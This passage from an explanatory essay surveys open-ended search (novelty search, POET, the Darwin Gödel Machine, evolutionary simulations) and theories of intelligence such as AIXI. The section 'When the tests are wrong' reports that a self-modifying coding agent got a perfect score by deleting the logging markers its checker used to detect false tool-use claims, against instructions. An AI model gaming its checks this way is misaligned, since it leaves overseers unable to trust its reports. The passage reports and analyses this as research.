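Most of these episodes also concern a different kind of formality from the one that Lehman and colleagues question. Ioffe and Szegedy lacked a good explanation, and Kingma and Ba lacked a valid proof, but all four were trying to reduce a precisely defined measure of error. Even large language models begin with a precisely defined task, since developers first train them to give high probability to the next word in a text. Brooks came closer to working without a problem statement, because his robots had no score to maximise, and his successes were modest. LeCun's history is therefore a good argument against demanding a proof before using a method, but it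 provides little evidence about whether machine learning would do better without formal problem statements, because so few researchers have tried working without them.

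## Experiments in open-ended search

A few researchers have tried open-ended search, mostly outside mainstream machine learning. In artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software, people have built simulated worlds whose inhabitants have no objective beyond surviving and copying themselves. In one of them, Thomas Ray's Tierra, self-copying programs competed for the resources of a simulated computer. Parasites evolved, and then programs immune to them. But Tierra and similar worlds eventually produced little that was new. They lacked what researchers call open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new and meaningful things without a fixed end point.

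Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied open-ended search in ordinary engineering problems. They claimed that a search without a fixed objective can find solutions that a search aimed directly at the objective misses. Lehman later led the paper on machine learning's blind spot, so the early experiments and the argument they support come from the same circle of researchers.

### Novelty search

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that rewarding progress towards an ambitious goal often misleads a search, because the steps that lead there may not resemble it. Someone with a finger stuck in each end of a woven finger trap must first push them together to get free, but a score that rewarded pulling them apart would penalise that step. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive and the useful intermediate results "stepping stones".

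They tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the network by mutation, starting with simple networks and adding connections over time. One version of the algorithm favoured networks whose robots finished close to the exit. The maze had dead ends that ran towards the exit, so a robot stuck in one scored well.

The other version ignored the exit and favoured robots that finished somewhere new. It scored a robot's finishing point x by

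ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing points of other robots and dist is the squared distance. With k at 2, a robot that finishes 1 unit from each of its two nearest neighbours scores 1. A robot that finishes 3 units from one and 4 from the other scores (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5, and so has more offspring, even if it is further from the exit. The program also kept an archive of the most novel finishing points, so that it would not be rewarded for going back to them.

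Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Objective-based search, which rewarded closeness to the exit, solved it in 3, and choosing parents at random solved it in 4. In an easier maze, novelty search and objective-based search both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and objective-based search about 56,000.

Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Early robots fell over, and novelty search rewarded falling in a new way. Once the robots had fallen in most of the ways available, staying up for a few steps was one of the few new things left to do. The best walkers from each run covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when distance was the objective.

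The maze was designed to be deceptive. Measuring the distance to the exit along the corridors instead of through the walls would have removed the deception, but the designer would have needed to know the route. The experiment shows that rewarding apparent progress does not always help, but it does not show how often real problems resemble this maze. Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that novelty search is "better".

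Their other tests show how much novelty search depended on its designers' choices. When they removed two outer walls, robots could earn novelty by wandering into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for objective-based search. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so that two robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Although novelty search did not reward robots for getting closer to the exit, its designers still had to specify the simulator and an exact measure of difference for the program to maximise.

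### Terrains that a program invents

In novelty search the maze never changed. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, had a program invent the problems as well as solve them. POET begins with one simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. It then repeats three operations:

1. It mutates existing terrains, for example by making the stumps higher or the gaps wider. It keeps a new terrain only if the walker it starts with scores between 50 and 300 there, so that the terrain is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it gives priority to terrains unlike earlier ones.
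2. It trains each walker on its own terrain.
3. It tries walkers on one another's terrains, and a newcomer that does better replaces the resident.

A walker gains points for moving forward, receives small penalties for tilting its body and straining its joints, and loses 100 points if it falls. Wang and colleagues counted a terrain as solved if the walker reached the end with at least 230 points.

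Wang and colleagues took three hard terrains that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them, five times on each. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. The researchers then tried a more sensible comparison, training walkers on a planned series of terrains that grew steadily harder until they reached the target, with as much training as POET had used. This often worked for the easiest class of target but fell well short on the harder ones.

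One walker improved by moving between terrains, a step the planned course lacked. On flat ground it had learned to shuffle forward on bent knees. Its copy on a terrain with small stumps kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat ground, where it reached a score of 349 after more training. The shuffling walker reached 309 with the same amount of further training but no transfer. In three runs with transfers switched off, POET solved none of the terrains in the hardest class.

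Wang and colleagues chose their targets from terrains that POET had already solved, which favours POET, and they acknowledged that it cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The world was also closed. The simulator and the reward formula stayed fixed, and a terrain was a short list of numbers for stumps, gaps, steps and roughness, each with a maximum. POET could make a stump higher, but it could not invent a new kind of obstacle, such as a river. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledged that the limited terrain and the lack of a general measure of open-ended progress had made the original hard to judge, and it introduced a richer way of drawing terrain.

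Jeff Clune, who helped design POET, turned this line of work into a research programme in 2019. He proposed "AI-generating algorithms" that would produce a general AI by themselves, searching for network designs, learning rules and training environments. He contrasted them with the usual approach, in which people discover the components of intelligence one by one and then try to fit them together. Clune thought his approach might be faster, partly because learned solutions have so often replaced hand-designed ones, the pattern behind the bitter lesson.

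Novelty search and POET are older methods that relied on random mutation, and most random changes to a long computer program break it. Language models trained on code offered a better source of variation because they can propose changes that a programmer might make. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces how researchers went from using models to propose changes to building agents that rewrite their own code.

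### Proving a change or trying it

Self-improving programs allow an unusually direct comparison between formal proof and evolutionary trial, because researchers have proposed a version that relies on each.

Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine in 2003. It would start with axioms that describe its own code, its hardware, its environment and the utility it is to maximise, utility being a number for how well things go. While it worked on its tasks, it would also search systematically for proofs, and it would rewrite its code only after proving that

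expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side includes any better rewrites it might find later, so a proof also shows that waiting for one of them isn't worthwhile.

Some improvements lend themselves to proof. A program that sorts 1,000 items by comparing every pair makes 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than 10,000 and provably gives the right order. A machine whose utility depended on speed might also be able to prove that switching to merge sort would raise its utility. It is harder to prove that a new tool for running tests would help a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. The effect depends on how the model responds to the new tool, which could lead it to make more mistakes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude that most changes cannot,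 in practice, be proved beneficial.

The Gödel machine would have a formal problem statement, mechanism and guarantee, but the guarantee would hold only as long as its assumptions did.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with an experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The program then tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

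After 80 rounds, the best agent had a more precise editing tool. It also made several attempts at each task and had a language model choose among them. Zhang and colleagues measured the gains on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real faults in Python projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
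| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet substituted | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with the model o3-mini substituted | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the leading agents on 200 of the SWE-bench tasks. Chance typically moves a score on that many tasks by three or four points, so a rise of 30 points is too large to be due to chance. Scores on smaller samples are less reliable. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7 per cent on the full set. A drop is expected when an agent is selected for having the highest of many noisy scores.

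They also ran the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the changes instead of each agent modifying itself, the gains soon tapered off. When the program kept only the latest working agent, one bad change held back everything that followed. In the full system, the line that led to the best agent included two changes that lowered the score at first. A search that discarded every variant worse than its parent would have abandoned that line, which supports the diversify half of diversify-and-filter.

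### When the tests are wrong

A system that replaces proof with testing is limited by the quality of its tests. Zhang and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to use the system to stop the language model from sometimes claiming to have used a tool when it had not. Their checking function detected false claims using markers that the agent's code wrote into its logs. One variant earned a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed not to. The model could still make false claims, but the checker could no longer detect them. A Gödel machine that used this score as its utility function could have made the same change and proved that it was an improvement.

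In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of these, about 82 tasks or 16 per cent of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. In September Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed".

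This weakens the SWE-bench scores as a measure of programming ability more than it weakens the comparison between agents. The starting and evolved agents faced the same faulty tests and used the same language model, so both had access to whatever it had memorized in training. Better tools might still have helped the model use what it had memorized, which is why the transfer to Polyglot matters. Zhang and colleagues considered Polyglot less likely to have been in the training data, and an agent that had evolved without it scored twice as high on it as the starting agent.

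Much of the Darwin Gödel Machine was formally specified. People chose the test suite and wrote the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive, and the system could not change those rules or the language model. The search also had an objective, because an agent's test score affected its chance of becoming a parent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that self-improvement can work without proof, but weaker evidence that it can work without a problem statement.

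Later systems have loosened some of these constraints. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its whole line of descendants. If one agent scores 35 per cent and its descendants never exceed 36, while another scores 30 and has descendants that reach 50, the Darwin Gödel Machine would at first favour the first agent. A measure based on descendants would favour the second, in effect selecting for evolvability. Hyperagents, from 2026, goes further by letting the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, which is fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits Hyperagents with gains in more than one domain, but any claim of a gain still depends on a test that someone has defined.

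### A learning rule found by search

Lehman and colleagues complained that people still build learning algorithms by hand. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed part of this complaint when they reported in *Nature* a reinforcement learning rule that a program had discovered.

In Q-learning, a person decides what targets the program should adjust its guesses towards. Oh and colleagues used a second neural network to set the targets instead. Many agents played many games, and each adjusted its behaviour and predictions towards these targets. The researchers' program then calculated how small changes to the second network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusted that network accordingly. Some of the agents' predictions had no assigned meaning, so the search had to find a use for them.

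A learning rule discovered by a program on 57 Atari games outperformed the leading hand-designed rules on those games. It also did well on games not used to discover it, and training on a wider range of games produced a rule that performed better on unfamiliar ones. But the search was as formal as other reinforcement learning methods, since its objective was reward and it improved the rule by gradient descent rather than mutation and selection. The result is therefore evidence for having programs find learning rules, but not for removing objectives.

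### Evolution without a reward

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have imitated evolution more closely. *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes simulations led by Aaron Walsman in which thousands of agents live on a grid. Each agent has a small neural network for a brain and must find food and water to survive and reproduce. It receives no reward and learns nothing during its life. Its offspring inherit its network with random mutations, so networks that are better at gathering resources spread.

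In some of these worlds, food was far from water. Agents that could sense only their own square rarely evolved to travel between them, but agents with better senses, such as an internal compass, reliably did. Whether agents evolved to attack one another also depended on their sensors. In small worlds, a useful behaviour might appear and then disappear because of an early accident or a harmful mutation, while larger populations had time to recover.

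No one scored these agents, so the experiment lacked a problem statement like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. But the researchers specified the grid, the resources, the sensors, the rules of combat and the way networks mutate, so an agent could discover a new route to the water but not a new kind of food. The behaviours that have emerged so far are simple. Walsman wants to know what an environment and its inhabitants need before a given behaviour can emerge, and he does not present the work as a way to engineer AI systems in the near term.

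Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, arranges approaches by how much the designer fixes, from ordinary machine learning to simulations in which even self-copying has to emerge. Removing an assumption leaves one less that could be wrong, but the computer then spends more of its time on uninteresting behaviour, and researchers may struggle to recognise intelligence if it appears. Hannun suggests a compromise that starts with organisms able to copy themselves and lets the rules of copying, development and selection evolve. He presents this as a hypothesis, based on the single case of life on Earth.

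### Defining open-endedness

Some researchers in this field think open-endedness itself needs a formal definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. The output is a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, terrains or ways of playing a game. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, artifact T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E denotes its expected value.

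The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ beyond T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

An observer who stops watching at any point will therefore always find something harder to predict further ahead. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that watching for longer always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

Novelty and learnability are both necessary. A television showing random static is learnable at first, but once the observer knows the odds for each dot, later static is no harder to predict than earlier static, so it isn't novel. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the picture may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

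Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aeronautics finds nothing new in them, but a student of engineering finds them both novel and learnable. The observer also chooses the loss, which determines which features of an artifact matter. Hughes and colleagues consider human observers the most important, partly because people can't oversee a system whose output they no longer understand.

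Under this definition, POET is open-ended for a time, because its terrains mutate unpredictably but in steps small enough that each one resembles its ancestors. It stops being open-ended once its walkers can cross every terrain its parameters allow. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, began to run out of novelty after about a month of training. A language model trained on a fixed set of text isn't open-ended to an observer that can model that text, although Hughes and colleagues allow that retraining or new material in the prompt could change this.

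AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, qualifies as open-ended in this sense because strong players kept finding its play both surprising and instructive. Go has fixed rules and a fixed objective, so open-endedness doesn't require an open world or the absence of a goal. It does depend on the observer, since someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in AlphaGo. A system can also be open-ended without having explored everything. Other researchers found strategies that beat programs like AlphaGo and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

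The definition also covers a simple random walk, which few people would call open-ended. Suppose a counter moves one step up or down at each toss of a fair coin, and an observer predicts its position, with the squared error as the loss. The best prediction is the last position seen, and the expected loss is T − t, the number of tosses from that position to the one being predicted. After 10 tosses, the expected loss is 1 for toss 11 and 10 for toss 20, and it keeps growing for later tosses, so the counter is novel. After 15 tosses, the expected loss for toss 20 has fallen to 5, so the counter is also learnable.

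Hughes and colleagues could reply that no one interested in ideas or inventions would choose this loss, since in their account the loss represents what the observer finds interesting. But the definition then leaves the hardest part to whoever chooses the loss, much as the designers of novelty search had to decide what counted as a difference. Once researchers have settled on an observer, the definition gives them a formal way to test a claim of open-endedness. But a coin and a counter would satisfy it, so it would be too weak as a problem statement for building an inventive system.

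## The case that intelligence has a mathematical theory

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness depends on the observer, but other researchers have looked for a mathematical account of intelligence that holds for animals, people and machines. They count evolution and deep learning as evidence that one exists, because these very different processes have both produced systems that can handle a wide range of tasks. The most complete account so far describes an ideal agent that no one can build.

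### A measure of intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that many stress learning and adaptation. They inferred that an intelligent individual must be able to deal with situations it cannot fully anticipate, the ability that Lehman and colleagues find missing from machine learning. They condensed the definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

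To make this exact, Legg and Hutter have an agent send actions to an environment, which answers each one with an observation and a reward. Unlike an MDP, this needs no list of states, and what happens next may depend on everything that has happened so far. An environment is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, provided that a computer program can calculate them. Without this condition, most environments would have no structure to learn, and no computer could test an agent in them. Legg and Hutter knew of no evidence that the physical universe falls outside the computable environments, which they called "the largest reasonable space".

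There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter turned to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58.

They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A long series of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the series will reproduce it. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

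Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 13, so the first weighs eight times as much. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one gets more than four times as much from the pair as an agent with the opposite results.

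Legg and Hutter also avoided a discount factor by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so their formula has no built-in horizon of the kind that Lehman and colleagues criticise. The formula also favours breadth. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

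### The agent that considers every program

Hutter had already described the agent that scores highest on this measure. He introduced it in 2000 and called it AIXI. It extends Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, in which a predictor considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI does the same for environments. It gives the observations and rewards e, after actions a, the probability

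ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(e | a)

and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under ξ. As evidence arrives, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it.

Suppose AIXI controls the delivery robot, and two programs have predicted the town equally well so far. One is 100 bits long and models a town without street markets, while the other is 110 bits long and includes a market on Saturdays. The shorter program starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour. On Saturday a market blocks the road. The shorter program had given this a one-in-a-million chance and the longer one a one-in-two chance, so the odds are now nearly 500 to 1 in favour of the longer program. No engineer had to think of street markets, because AIXI considers all possible programs, including those for towns with markets.

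AIXI's defenders say that it leaves out nothing computable because it gives every computable environment a weight above zero. In the replicator equation, by contrast, a share can be zero, and it then stays at zero. Friedman proposed treating people as if they had a probability for every conceivable event, and AIXI would actually have one for every event that a program can describe.

But giving a possibility some weight does not prepare an agent for it. Legg and Hutter give an example themselves. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, any intelligent player says yes again, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means doing what is most likely to succeed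 given what one knows, even if it sometimes fails.

AIXI would consider the world with the gun but give it a tiny weight, and one yes would end the game before AIXI could learn more. A forager who leaves an unfamiliar mushroom alone follows a rule that guards against many unlisted dangers, and loses little by it. AIXI would be as cautious only if its experience or its starting weights favoured worlds in which unfamiliar things are dangerous. AIXI removes the need to list what may happen, but leaves open how much weight each surprise should get.

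### What AIXI cannot do

No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program that produces some data requires knowing which shorter candidates never finish, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the measure into a practical test, but had to estimate it because it is computable only in the limit of unlimited time. Hutter's reduced version of the agent, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Even when l is 100, there are more than 10³⁰ such programs.

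Defenders of AIXI reply that an unreachable ideal can still be a standard, as Carnot's ideal engine is for real engines. The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can calculate the Carnot engine's efficiency from two temperatures, but no one can calculate what AIXI would do in a realistic case.

Another objection concerns the choice of "reference machine", the computer language used to measure program length. This choice has a limited effect on plain prediction because a translator from one machine to another has a fixed length. Changing machines therefore changes the complexity of anything, and the limit on a Solomonoff predictor's errors, by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

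For any computable policy that earns a little reward, such as driving the robot in circles round the depot, Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which a very short program describes a punishing world. That world looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but after any other action it never gives reward again. An agent that starts out believing in the punishing world stays with the policy, so it never meets any evidence against its belief.

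In one version of this construction, the punishing world has ten times the weight of everything else, about 0.91 against 0.09. If total reward is scaled between 0 and 1, an agent that stops circling can expect at most 0.09. It will keep circling as long as it expects more than 0.1 from circling, even if another policy would actually earn 0.9. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic. Under one such prior, AIXI predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops AIXItl from acting at all.

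The measure of intelligence has the same defect, because scores depend on the choice of machine. An agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine, and an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy, some environments reward what it does and punish the alternative.

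One reply is that these machines are contrived, and that a natural machine would have no punishing world among its shortest programs, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Hutter had suggested requiring a short translator to and from some ordinary machine, but someone still has to choose the ordinary machine. The requirement may not rule out many contrived machines either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine in the example above needs a translator of only four bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and the translator in the other direction is short if the dogma is simple.

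Knight's doubt about probabilities for unique events also applies to AIXI. It assigns a probability to every computable possibility, and those probabilities depend on a choice of machine that no evidence supports. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for how they weight those environments.

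A more promising reply is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling, where the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. A dogmatic robot would then occasionally leave the depot and discover that nothing terrible happened. Another method, BayesExp, approaches the best achievable reward on average whichever machine one chooses, but Leike and Hutter warn that it has to take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous, such as eating the mushroom.

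Some losses are unavoidable, however intelligent the agent. Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives the example of two worlds with two doors. In one world the left door leads to reward forever and the right door to none, and in the other it is the reverse. An agent that has to choose before it knows which world it is in cannot be sure of doing well. Hutter had shown in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no agent can eventually match a fully informed one in every environment. Unlike a single agent, a population can have some members take each door, and the survivors can reproduce.

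AIXI is also not part of the world it models. It could learn that no reward ever follows a plunge into the canal, but none of its hypotheses contains the machinery that does its reasoning, because every hypothesis is computable and AIXI is not. For the same reason, if two AIXIs met, neither's hypotheses would include the other. Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein addressed this with agents that consult a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about what such agents will do. Kosoy objects that many oracles are possible and that all the agents must use the same one, so someone has to coordinate their designs in advance.

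Kosoy adds that AIXI applies Occam's razor to the wrong thing. Physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are short. AIXI instead looks for a short description of its own observations and actions. A description of the colours reaching a person's retina, for example, would be very complicated even if the physics behind it were simple.

Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, would replace this approach with an evolutionary one. They consider it a fatal flaw that a reasoner like AIXI needs a suitable prior before it starts. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, they propose that knowledge grows when a process starts with a problem, tries variants and keeps the better ones. A single-celled paramecium does this when it meets an obstacle and tries directions until one is clear. They argue that neural network training does it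 too. Their scheme avoids the prior, but it covers nearly every search method. It also still begins with a problem and a way of measuring solutions, so it is not evidence that intelligence can do without a problem statement.

### Momentum or fitness

The faults of AIXI do not show that a better theory is impossible. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo called the expectation that such a theory exists "realism about rationality" and explained why he doubted it. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or biological fitness.

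Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 1,000-kilogram car moving at 20 metres per second hits an identical parked car and the two lock together, they move off at 10 metres per second, regardless of their colour, engine or driver. Fitness has no such formula in terms of an organism's basic traits. A zebra mussel's fitness depends on its shell, its larvae, the lake's chemistry, the local ducks and many other details. Ngo did not count AIXI as the simple theory that realists expect, for the same reason that he did not count physics as a simple theory of biology.

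Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, because human brains, human concepts and neural networks are all messy. He conceded that people can do many tasks they did not evolve to do, and that this supports the other side. But he argued that animals such as the mussels in the Great Lakes can also be fit in a new environment without their fitness being easy to formalise.

Kosoy disputed the comparison, arguing that fitness, the expected number of descendants, is quite precise under normal conditions and that biologists have useful mathematics about it. Applying that mathematics to a particular species takes further research, as applying any theory does. Ngo answered that one can likewise define intelligence as expected performance on a broad range of tasks, but that this gives a way to measure intelligence, not a model of how it works. The same objection applies to the formula for Υ,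 which is short because everything difficult is inside V, the reward that the agent earns.

Kosoy argued mainly that Occam's razor itself favours a simple theory of reasoning. People expect fundamental physics to be simple, and they expect a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents. No one expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those on all planets. A human brain is like the coastline, full of accidents, but reasoning in general is more like physics. In one respect it is even more fundamental, because people use it to discover physics. Kosoy therefore expected a simple theory of possible minds, although particular minds are complicated.

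Ngo admitted that he found it hard to formulate his answer, and offered an analogy. People can use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, even though mathematics is far more complex than the game, so a tool for understanding something can be more complicated than the thing itself. The analogy undermines the inference from "people need reasoning to discover physics" to "reasoning is simple", but reasoning could still be simple for some other reason.

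Another participant in the debate gave the example of multiplying square matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method for two matrices with n rows takes about n³ steps. A cleverer method takes about n^2.8, which for 1,000 rows is roughly a quarter as many, ignoring overheads. Methods with exponents near 2.4 are much more complicated still. If algorithms get messier as they get better, the best algorithms for intelligence might be too messy for anyone to prove much about them.

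Kosoy answered that a theory would be possible either way. Perhaps matrix multiplication has a best exponent, and mathematicians can find an understandable method that reaches it and prove that nothing does better. Or perhaps the methods get endlessly more complicated as they improve, and mathematicians can prove that instead. A theory of intelligence could similarly predict how performance depends on a program's length and computing time without supplying the best program. Even for matrix multiplication, Kosoy is only guessing that one of these proofs exists.

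### Whether theories of fitness mattered

Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which looked for mathematical foundations of rational agents, thought Ngo had picked the wrong point of disagreement. He agreed with Ngo that rationality is more like fitness than momentum, but thought this made little difference, because biologists need the theory of evolution even though fitness is a rough concept. MIRI's critics sounded to him like people telling biologists they don't need to know about evolution.

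Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that theories of fitness have had far less practical effect than theories of physics. GPS, for example, depends on corrections from relativity. Without them, the satellites' clocks would gain about 38 microseconds a day, enough time for light to travel more than 11 kilometres. Shah struggled to name anything comparable that came from understanding reproductive fitness. Someone who wants to know how antidepressants work would learn more by studying animals that have taken them than by studying reproductive fitness.

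Others found this plainly wrong, pointing out that evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. Shah found the example plausible, but suspected that doctors would have noticed the problem eventually, after more deaths. He explained that he had meant mathematical knowledge of what makes particular organisms fit, and agreed that the mathematics of natural selection, together with genetics, had probably been very influential in medicine. Much of the dispute had therefore come from using "evolution" and "fitness" interchangeably.

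Demski also mentioned kin selection, a theory built on fitness. In its simplest form, a gene for helping relatives spreads if r × b > c, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the relative, b is the number of offspring the relative gains, and c is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a gene for giving up one offspring to help a sibling spreads only if the sibling gains more than two. The rule holds for both ants and ground squirrels, which is a good reason to think that a messy quantity can support a general law.

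Shah and Demski then agreed to narrow the question to whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build many layers on. A programmer who writes x + y can forget about the circuits underneath because they practically never fail. If each of ten layers were only 80 per cent reliable, and all had to work, the whole would work about 11 per cent of the time. Shah expected a theory of rationality to support conclusions one layer up, but real AI systems to be at least two layers up. Demski was more hopeful. Daniel Filan, who also took part, replied to Shah that engineers can build on imperfect layers if they know how often each one fails, just as computers can work with some broken transistors.

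*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page that traces the debate, separates two doubts that the discussion had conflated. Ngo doubts that a precise theory exists, while Shah mainly doubts that it would help with real systems. Ngo later restated his doubt with an analogy to biological fitness. Biologists can compare the fitness of two animals, but "perfect fitness" makes no sense, since it would seem to require an organism that lives forever and has unlimited offspring. He suggested that perfect rationality might be equally meaningless, in which case studying it, as work on AIXI does, would be the wrong way to understand real intelligence.

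### Kosoy's research programme

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to supply the missing theory. Its purpose is to make AI safe, but much of it would matter to anyone who wants to understand intelligence. Kosoy starts from AIXI and treats its faults as problems to solve.

AIXI does well only on average, over all the worlds in its prior. Kosoy instead wants a proof that an agent will learn to do well in whichever world it is actually in, under stated assumptions. Statisticians call this a frequentist guarantee. Part of the evidence that such guarantees exist comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who could gather berries and escape from lions, yet their descendants can write software and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some general property that makes them succeed in new environments.

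Human success with software and rockets is only a hint that intelligence has a general theory, because people chose to work on these things, built tools to suit their own abilities and drew on generations of accumulated knowledge. Still, a general explanation looks more attractive for a species that succeeds at thousands of new tasks than for a mussel that succeeds in one new lake.

Learning can be difficult even in simple worlds. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after entering the right password of 20 binary digits. This world takes only about 20 more bits to describe than one with no password, but an agent that tries the passwords one by one needs about half a million attempts on average. With 40 digits, it needs about half a trillion. Since a world can be simple in Kolmogorov's sense but practically impossible to learn, Occam's razor cannot be the whole explanation of why learning works.

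Researchers have efficient methods with guarantees for some Markov decision processes (MDPs) with a modest number of states, but only by assuming that the agent can undo any mistake. Without that assumption, even approximating the best behaviour is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no efficient general method. Most of the theory also assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. A learner that can only handle simple hypotheses has little reason to expect that one of them fully describes the real world. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to drop the realizability assumption by allowing hypotheses that describe the world only in part.

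### Two working intelligences

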